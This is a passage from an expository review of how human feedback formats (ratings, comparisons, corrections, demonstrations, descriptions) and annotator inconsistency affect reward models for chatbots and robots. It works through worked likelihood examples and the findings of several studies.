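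The paper's overall rate of inconsistency for PRISM is even harder to interpret. The paper counts 136 of 683 similar pairs, or 19.9%, as inconsistent. Only 65 of the 136 remained when the researchers required identical prompts and identical replies, and giving different replies different scores is not inconsistent. A robustness check on a much larger set of pairs gives a rate of about 55%.

For the rewording test, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers considered three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words. A person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a similar request that mentioned "suppressing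 automatic shutdown mechanisms".

The rate depended heavily on the subject. About 24% of people gave the two reactor prompts scores more than 30 points apart, but only 5% did so for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. The study used only three pairs, and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, so the averages could be quite different for other prompts.

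### What happens when developers filter annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moves average scores by over 13 points. Both figures need qualification.

The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If the halves are about equal in size, removing one would change the overall average by only about half that much.

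The reversals come from simulations that drew five annotators at a time. In the appendix, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when the simulations used only the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. Some prompts were presumably so close to an even split that any change of annotators could change the verdict.

"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning here. For each annotator, the researchers calculated

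inconsistency = variance of their scores within one theme ÷ average variance of random sets of their scores

where a theme is a kind of harm, such as self-harm. This does not involve asking anyone the same question twice. Suppose an annotator scores "What is a safe dose?" at 2 and "How much would poison someone?" at 95. They would look highly inconsistent if both prompts were in the same theme, although they had told a harmless question from a dangerous one. Someone who gave everything in the theme 90 would look perfectly consistent.

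Scores near the top of the scale also have less room to vary, which could partly explain why the "consistent" annotators gave higher scores. A developer who filtered on this measure might remove the most discerning annotators and end up with a chatbot that refuses too much. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### The same words read and heard

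Annotators can also judge the same output differently depending on how it is presented. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses. One group read the responses and another heard them in a synthetic voice. About nine people in each group rated each response.

The two groups preferred the same response for 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. They agreed more often when the difference in average ratings was large, so many of the disagreements were about close pairs, on which two groups of readers might also have disagreed. But noise doesn't explain all the disagreement, because the effect of listening differed significantly from prompt to prompt.

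Length raised readers' ratings about 40% more than listeners'. In their written explanations, readers mentioned "detail" more often, while listeners more often mentioned "user" and "help". The preferred response changed in 68% of cases for prompts that made sense only given the previous turn, compared with 35% for other prompts.

Both groups may be right. A list of twelve side effects may be useful on a screen but tiresome to listen to, so a person could reasonably want different answers from a written chatbot and a spoken one. Their preference would be stable but would depend on the medium. A developer who trained a voice assistant on readers' choices would still end up with answers that don't suit listeners.

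### Experts who disagree for good reasons

Disagreement between annotators doesn't show that they have no preferences. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health prompts on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 means identical scores and a value near 0 means the scores have nothing in common.

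The lowest figure was for whether a response made the chatbot's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5. When a colleague gave a response a 4, this psychiatrist gave it a 2 in 163 of 170 cases.

Interviews showed that the psychiatrists' scores differed because they applied different standards. The stricter one gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded the user that an AI, not a professional, had written them, and few responses did. The colleague was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which matches neither standard.

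The experts gave these explanations after rating, so they could have come up with them to justify their scores. But the strict psychiatrist's rule fits the scores closely, which makes it more credible. A developer can also learn from the written rule exactly what to change in the chatbot, which is almost impossible to work out from hundreds of 2s alone.

### Using formats to check each other

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many RLHF judgements are sound, particularly when one response is clearly better. Other studies support this, including *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people judged pairs of chatbot responses to questions they had previously asked, so they had a real interest in the result. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it "much better", and in 58.6% where they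 had called it "slightly better". The sample is too small to establish the difference, but the researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable and used only the strong ones for their reward model.

Narrower questions may also help. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in the opposite order, their rating never changed by more than one point. However, similarity is easier to judge than quality, and a one-point change is sizable on such a short scale.

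Conflicting answers across formats can be useful information. An annotator who gives A and B the same rating but picks A when forced to choose probably has a weak preference or none, which the choice alone would not show.

The Bradley–Terry model already treats inconsistent choices as a sign of a weak preference, so developers could reply that they don't need a second format for this. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that treating inconsistency this way is often reasonable, but point out that the model can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference. Suppose an annotator always picks whichever response comes second, and A comes second 75% of the time. The model would infer a preference for A, even though the annotator has none.

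Repeating items and changing their order can catch answers that don't reflect preferences the annotator already holds. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but that is only enough to identify the least consistent annotators. If someone gives the same answer 80% of the time, 20 repeats would measure that rate to within about 18 percentage points.

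An annotator can give the same answer on a retest even if that answer doesn't serve their goal. They might overlook the 50 mg error both times, or always take "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative". Asking for reasons can reveal the second problem, and developers can test a stated reason by using it to predict the annotator's other judgments. An annotator who says they rejected B because of the dose should also reject a curt answer that recommends 50 mg, and should accept B once the dose is corrected. If they don't, the dose was probably not their main reason.

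### Which format to believe

Annotators can agree because they share a bias or have all missed the same error, so agreement alone doesn't show which format to trust when two formats produce conflicting answers. A developer who trusted the format with more agreement would usually choose comparisons.

Another possibility is to trust the format closest to real use, which works well for choosing between text and audio but can mislead when choosing between separate ratings and comparisons. It seems to favour separate ratings, since a chatbot's user normally sees one answer and would never notice some of the small differences that a comparison brings out. But an annotator might give the friendly 50 mg answer 9 out of 10 when they see it alone, and reject it when the 5 mg answer beside it leads them to look up the dose. The comparison is then the better guide, because users want the right dose even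 if they wouldn't notice a wrong one.

The correct dose doesn't depend on anyone's preference, so the developer can check which feedback format led annotators to it. When annotators apply the developer's policy, the developer can likewise check their answers against that policy. The developer has neither standard when the annotator's own preference is what counts, as it might be for tone.

In that case, the developer could show the annotator both answers and ask which one they stand by. The owner of the two gambles might lower their price for the long shot after seeing how the trades cost them $4. This third answer may depend on how the developer asks the question, but the annotator gives it after considering everything that the two formats brought to mind.

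Some annotators will still prefer the friendly answer when they rate and the curt one when they compare, and see nothing wrong with that. They may have no settled preference about tone for any feedback format to measure. The developer can let users choose the tone, but will have to pick the default without guidance from the annotators.

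## Combining several formats in one reward model

Suppose a pharmacist picks answer A over answer B and then corrects the dose in B. A reward model can learn from both the choice and the correction if there is a rule for how much each should count, so the developer doesn't have to discard either.

Jeon and colleagues get such a rule from their account of feedback as a choice. For any candidate reward, the choice rule gives the probability that an annotator would respond as they did, which statisticians call the likelihood of the response. If the responses are independent once the reward is fixed, the likelihood of all of them is the product of the separate ones:

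P(click and correction | reward) = P(click | reward) × P(correction | reward)

Each format keeps its own choice set, grounding and reliability parameter β. An annotator who compares well but demonstrates badly would have a high β for comparisons and a low one for demonstrations.

### One click and one correction

Suppose the developer thinks the annotator is equally likely to care only about the right dose, only about brevity or only about warmth. An answer's reward is 2 if it has the quality the annotator cares about and 0 if it doesn't.

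The annotator first picks A, which is curt and says 5 mg, over B, which is friendly and says 50 mg. They then choose one of three options for B: correct the dose, cut the friendly greeting, or leave B as it is. They correct the dose. Both formats have a β of 1.

If the annotator cares about the dose, correcting it is worth 2 and the other two options are worth 0, so the chance that they correct it is e² ÷ (e² + 1 + 1), or 0.79. If they care about warmth, correcting the dose and leaving B alone are equally good, and the chance falls to 0.47.

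| | Dose | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of clicking A | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Chance of correcting the dose | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Product | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Probability of this reward after the click alone | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| After the correction alone | 58% | 8% | 34% |
| After both | 82% | 11% | 7% |

The click makes warmth unlikely but doesn't show whether the annotator chose A for its dose or its brevity, because A has both. The correction makes brevity unlikely, since someone who wanted a short answer would probably have cut the greeting. Together, they make dose more likely than either of the other two explanations.

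Developers can use the same rule to train a neural network. The negative logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' negative logarithms, so they add the losses from the different formats and train one reward model on the total. The reliability parameters control how strongly each format influences the model.

The assumption of independence is easy to break. Suppose the developer also asks for ratings straight after the click, and the annotator rates A higher just to be consistent. If the developer counts the rating as a second independent judgement of equal strength, the probability of warmth drops from 6% to under 1%, although the rating adds no new information. Similarly, if an annotator misses the overdose, clicks on B and then praises it in a comment, multiplying the likelihoods counts one oversight as two separate pieces of evidence.

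### When the system trusts a format too much

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied what happens when the developer gets β wrong. Many earlier projects had set it to 1 or another fixed value for every format. The researchers found that overrating people's reliability does much more harm than underrating it.

The reason is that a system with a high β has no room for mistakes. If someone picks an option that is worse than the best one by some amount of reward, then

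P(their choice | true reward) ≤ exp(−β × that amount)

so the probability of the true reward collapses as β grows. Suppose an annotator who cares about the dose clicks on B by accident, and then correctly fixes the dose in a series of other answers. With β for clicks at 1, it takes four of these corrections before the system considers dose more likely than warmth again. If the developer sets β at 5, it takes twenty. At 0.2, one is enough. The low setting has a cost too, since the system also learns less from every correct click, but the annotator can make up for that with a few more clicks.

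Ghosal and colleagues also try to prove that a low β is safe when people make no mistakes, arguing that the true reward then fits their choices as well as any other reward does. The proof leaves out the denominator of the choice rule, and the claim isn't true in general. As in the Bradley–Terry model, a reward that puts A further ahead always fits a choice of A better, so another reward can fit error-free choices better than the true one does. The paper's simulations are better support for the practical advice than this proof.

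Developers can estimate β by telling people what to aim for and seeing how often they choose well. Ghosal and colleagues tried this with seven people on a grid of coloured tiles. They told each participant what every colour was worth, and collected five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five sets of colour values. They deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the marker move six steps a second and slide onwards if the person didn't press a key in time.

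For each reward, the researchers fitted β to the data from the other four. The system learned better from demonstrations with the fitted β than with β set to 1. Fitting β made no significant difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the system could choose between the two formats.

The developer of a medical chatbot could do something similar with dosage questions that have known answers. But an annotator's reliability on dosage may be a poor predictor of their reliability on tone, where there are no known answers to calibrate against.

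A fitted β also can't correct a bias that is always in the same direction. In simulations, it helped with people who ignored later consequences, but not with people who were too optimistic about what would happen. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites research suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. A system that multiplies the likelihoods of their demonstrations and their comparisons would learn a style between the two. Lowering β for the demonstrations brings the car's driving closer to what people want, but the demonstrations still bias it towards bolder driving.

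### Which format to ask for next

Once every format has a likelihood, a system can work out in advance how much it expects to learn from each possible question. The expected information gain is

gain = uncertainty about the response now − average uncertainty about it if the reward were known

A question is useful if the system can't predict the response now, but could if it were given the annotator's preferences. Bıyık and colleagues give an example of a question that fails the second condition. A car has narrowed its owner's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 mph, and the owner is asked to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 mph. In theory the answer halves the range, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart, so the response would be close to random.

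The developer can then divide the gain by how long the annotator takes. Suppose a comparison takes 20 seconds and a correction takes a minute. The table continues the earlier example and adds a new pair of answers, one friendly with the right dose and one curt with the wrong dose.

| Question | Gain at the start | Per minute | Gain after a click on A | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 0.43 bits | 1.28 | 0.12 bits | 0.37 |
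| Change one thing in B | 0.46 bits | 0.46 | 0.45 bits | 0.45 |
| Friendly and right, or curt and wrong? | 0.43 bits | 1.28 | 0.47 bits | 1.41 |

At the start, comparing A with B is much more useful per minute than correcting B. After one comparison, repeating it is less useful per minute than a correction, even if we assume the annotator would judge the pair afresh. Comparing the new pair is more useful than either, because it separates the effect of dose from that of brevity. The case for a correction here therefore depends on whether the developer has the right pair to show. If the model never writes a friendly answer with the right dose, the annotator has to write it.

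Jeon and colleagues ran simulations in which a system learned how much a person valued different colours on a grid by choosing whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. Demonstrations were best early on, when the system knew little, but soon added little more. Comparisons narrowed the estimate more slowly but eventually further. A system that could use both learned quickly and ended up with a precise estimate.

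These simulated people never made mistakes, and a demonstration took them no more effort than a comparison. The selection rule also scored a comparison by its least helpful answer and a demonstration by its average result, which may have slightly favored demonstrations.

Ghosal and colleagues found that the order can reverse when people are unreliable. With the same low β for both formats, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations. Someone who demonstrates almost at random is choosing from a huge number of options, most of which reveal little about what they want. A comparison can offer two options that differ in exactly the respect that matters, so even an unreliable answer gives some information about it.

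Bıyık and colleagues prove that a system should collect demonstrations before it starts asking comparison questions. Intuitively, this is because the system can tailor its questions to what it has already learned, whereas people choose what to demonstrate. The researchers also report that, in two user studies with a robot arm, people preferred this approach and it learned more efficiently than the alternatives. But the proof only concerns the order, so if people demonstrate badly enough, a developer may do better to skip the demonstrations and spend the time on comparisons.

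*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that chooses among four formats: demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and a plain yes or no. In three of four simulated tasks, it selected one demonstration and then mostly comparisons. In the fourth, where demonstrations weren't available, it selected 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons. On average, it learned better than systems restricted to one format and better than a system that always took three demonstrations first.

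When Fitzgerald and colleagues added costs, their system asked many more yes-or-no questions. They assigned the costs themselves, from 20 for a demonstration down to 5 for a yes-or-no question, and divided each format's expected gain by the logarithm of its cost. The logarithm shrinks the fourfold difference between those two costs to less than twofold. It also means the best format can depend on whether the developer measures time in seconds or minutes, a problem that dividing by the time itself avoids. The researchers present their costs only as an example, and a developer would have to measure real ones.

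Asking questions also interrupts people. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) asks a question only when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds a penalty for interrupting them. The penalty is highest just after a question and then falls steadily.

### What the choice of format reveals

So far the system has chosen the format. Jeon and colleagues point out that when annotators choose it themselves, their choice is also evidence. For example, someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected its path shows that no available correction was good enough.

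Jeon and colleagues model this as a two-stage choice in which the person picks a format and then a response within it. The chance of picking a format grows exponentially with β₀ times the average reward of the behaviour their response in that format would produce, where β₀ measures how deliberately the person chooses between formats.

They tested the idea on a simulated grid with a goal and lava. When every possible correction would have taken the robot through the lava, the simulated person tended to switch it off, and the robot could be more confident that lava was bad. When the lava was elsewhere, the person tended to correct the path instead. The robot could then infer that reaching the goal mattered, because the person had chosen not to switch it off. Robots that made these inferences behaved better in new grids than robots that learned only from the response itself.

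People may, however, choose a format for other reasons. Jeon and colleagues note, for example, that they may avoid one that takes more effort. When the simulated person picked a format at random and the robot assumed the choice was deliberate, the robot drew the wrong conclusions and did considerably worse. Jeon and colleagues advise dropping the assumption if people seem to choose poorly.

The effort of writing a comment surely matters a lot in paid annotation. An annotator who leaves the comment box empty may be satisfied with the answer, or may see no reason to write because the pay is the same either way. A comment from someone who rarely writes one is better evidence of what they care about. If a pharmacist rates forty answers without commenting and then writes three sentences about a dose in the next one, the developer can reasonably conclude that the dose mattered more to them than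 any faults in the other forty.

### Six simulated formats

The 2025 experiments of Metz and colleagues covered more formats and harder tasks, using ten simulated environments. The agent has to make a body such as a cheetah or a humanoid move in six of them, control a robot arm in one, and drive a car in traffic in three.

Every environment has a true reward that software can read. The researchers trained expert agents on this reward, recorded clips of up to 50 steps from agents at various stages of training, and had software generate feedback on the clips.

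| Format | How the software produced it | What the reward model trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Sorted clips into ten bands by true reward | A clip and a number from 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | Picked the clip with the higher true reward and left out near-ties | The better clip over the worse one |
| Correction | Had experts continue from the clip's starting point and kept the best attempt if it beat the original | The expert's clip over the original |
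| Demonstration | Reused the experts' clips | The expert's clip over random behaviour |
| Description | Grouped similar moments and averaged their true reward | An average moment and a number |
| Descriptive preference | Compared two of these groups | One average moment over another |

The researchers generated five datasets for each format, each containing 10,000 clips or 10,000 groups of moments. They trained a reward model on each dataset, then used that model to train a new agent and measured how much true reward the agent earned.

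Other formats did as well as comparisons, and sometimes better. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, though demonstrations did better in the swimming robot environment. Some formats produced agents as good as the experts in three environments, but in others, such as the swimmer and a four-legged "ant", agents did much worse than they would have with the true reward.

Metz and colleagues then added random errors to the true reward before generating the feedback. As the errors grew, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons became much less accurate, while those trained on descriptions lost less accuracy. Moderate errors sometimes improved the final agent, especially when the feedback consisted of corrections. They suspect that the errors kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences between clips.

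How closely each reward model's scores tracked the true reward was a poor predictor of how well the agent performed. In the ant environment, the scores tracked the true reward closely, but the agents were still mediocre. In the humanoid environment, the match was weaker, particularly for demonstrations, yet the agents performed nearly as well as the experts. A developer who chose a feedback format by the accuracy of its reward model could therefore choose the wrong one.

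To combine the formats, Metz and colleagues put the scores of the six reward models on a common scale and averaged them. In the cheetah environment, the average did as well as the best single format. In the two-legged walker environment, it did no better than a typical single format and sometimes did worse. A second version gave more weight to scores with lower uncertainty, but it also failed in some cases.

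Averaging the six reward models is cruder than multiplying likelihoods. The models train separately, so a correction can't resolve an ambiguity left by a comparison, as it did in the drug-dose example. Averaging also gives a bad reward model the same weight as a good one. In an earlier trial on the cheetah, corrections were the weakest format, and every pair of formats that excluded them did better than either format alone. The trial had only four training runs, but it suggests that a few well-chosen formats can work better than all of them together.

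### What these experiments can show

The annotator was simulated and had abilities that people lack, most clearly when giving descriptions. A dataset of 10,000 clips contains about 500,000 moments, divided into 10,000 groups of about 50. Each description gave the reward model the average true reward of one group, so the full set amounted to reading off the reward function at 10,000 points. A comparison supplied at most one bit about the total rewards of two whole clips, so it is unsurprising that descriptions did well. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult. A person can say that a wrong dose is unacceptable in any tone, but can't give exact values for 10,000 kinds of situation.

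The same number of responses also takes different amounts of effort in different formats. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so 10,000 comparisons would take 8 to 14 hours. If a demonstration took only half a minute, 10,000 would take 83 hours. When the researchers cut the number of responses, results also worsened less for comparisons than for ratings and descriptions. However, they drew the smaller datasets from the full ones without recomputing the rating bands or the groups, which may have disadvantaged ratings and descriptions.

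Corrections and demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, in some environments for a million steps or more, so they conveyed skill as well as preferences. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) describes a method that counts the gain from learning what the person prefers separately from the gain from learning how to do the task. An annotator who can't control a robot's joints can't convey the skill the task requires, however clear their preferences are.

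The simulated errors were also simpler than human ones. They followed a bell curve of a similar relative size in every format, but each format has its own β because people aren't equally good at all of them. Kharyal and colleagues offer some reassurance about ratings. Eight people rated clips of simulated robots and often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same true reward, which a simulated annotator wouldn't do. Robots trained on these ratings still did only slightly worse than robots trained on simulated ratings.

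Metz and colleagues measured whether the final behaviour earned the true reward, so they tested the whole process from feedback to behaviour for an annotator whose goal is a known numerical reward. They showed that a learning system can use all six formats, and that comparisons have no special advantage when every response is accurate. Whether the other formats serve people's goals better depends on what feedback people can actually give in them.

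### What the reward model never receives

The last column of the table of formats shows another limit. The researchers turned every response into either a number or a preference pair before training began. Apple's researchers did the same with designers' sketches and revisions. This conversion loses some of the information that made a format rich, however well the annotator expressed it.

The worked calculation in the drug-dose example took into account that the annotator could have cut the greeting but didn't. If the developer reduces the correction to a pair, with the corrected B preferred to the original, that information is lost. The pair is still evidence that the annotator values including the dose, but it is no longer evidence against a preference for brevity, because both versions of B are equally long.

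| After the click on A and | Dose | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| the correction, with the options the annotator passed up | 82% | 11% | 7% |
| the same correction as a preference pair | 61% | 35% | 5% |

Reducing feedback to pairs is sometimes wise, since a hurried annotator may never have considered the greeting. But a pipeline that accepts only pairs also discards information about the options that careful annotators considered and rejected.

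Demonstrations lose more information when converted into pairs. Metz and colleagues paired each demonstration with random movement, which shows only that the expert is better than an agent moving at random. Almost any competent behaviour is better than that, so the pair contains little information about what separates a good gait from an excellent one. The researchers also tried other suboptimal behaviour in place of random movement, but it worked less well.

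These shortcuts exist because the full choice rule requires a sum over every response the annotator could have given, and nobody can list every possible essay or robot path. Jeon and colleagues note that exact inference is often intractable and that researchers rely on approximations. A preference pair is the crudest approximation, since it replaces the whole choice set with a single alternative. A developer could do better by comparing a correction with several others the annotator could plausibly have made, as the example did with three.

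Written reasons are harder to fit into the rule because they need a grounding. Developers can avoid specifying one by training the reward model on the text itself, as Ye and Benton did with written assessments of stories.

### Tests with people

More recent robotics work has let people use several formats or has tried to improve the feedback they give in one. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants taught a simulated robot arm with typed corrections and demonstrations. They corrected it five times in a row, and the robot updated its reward after each correction, so they could see the effect of one correction before writing the next. Participants rated the new method above other ways of learning from the same kind of feedback on all five questions. The study didn't compare words and demonstrations with choosing between two movements,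 so it doesn't show which works better.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has the robot explain what it is unsure about before it asks for another demonstration. For example, if someone's demonstrations vary a lot in how close the arm comes to a laptop, the robot infers that they haven't yet shown it whether the distance matters, and tells them so. In tests with people and a real robot arm, requests with explanations led to better rewards than random requests did. The demonstrations became more useful because people knew the purpose of each one, and explaining a request is easier than introducing a new feedback format.

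Both studies scored the robot against a reward the researchers knew. In the first, researchers gave participants a preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and participants corrected the arm to match it. This makes success easy to measure, but it also avoids the problem of the pharmacist, who has no view on greetings until a form asks for one. To find out whether the formats serve people's own goals, researchers would have to let participants decide what the robot should avoid, and ask them afterwards whether it does.
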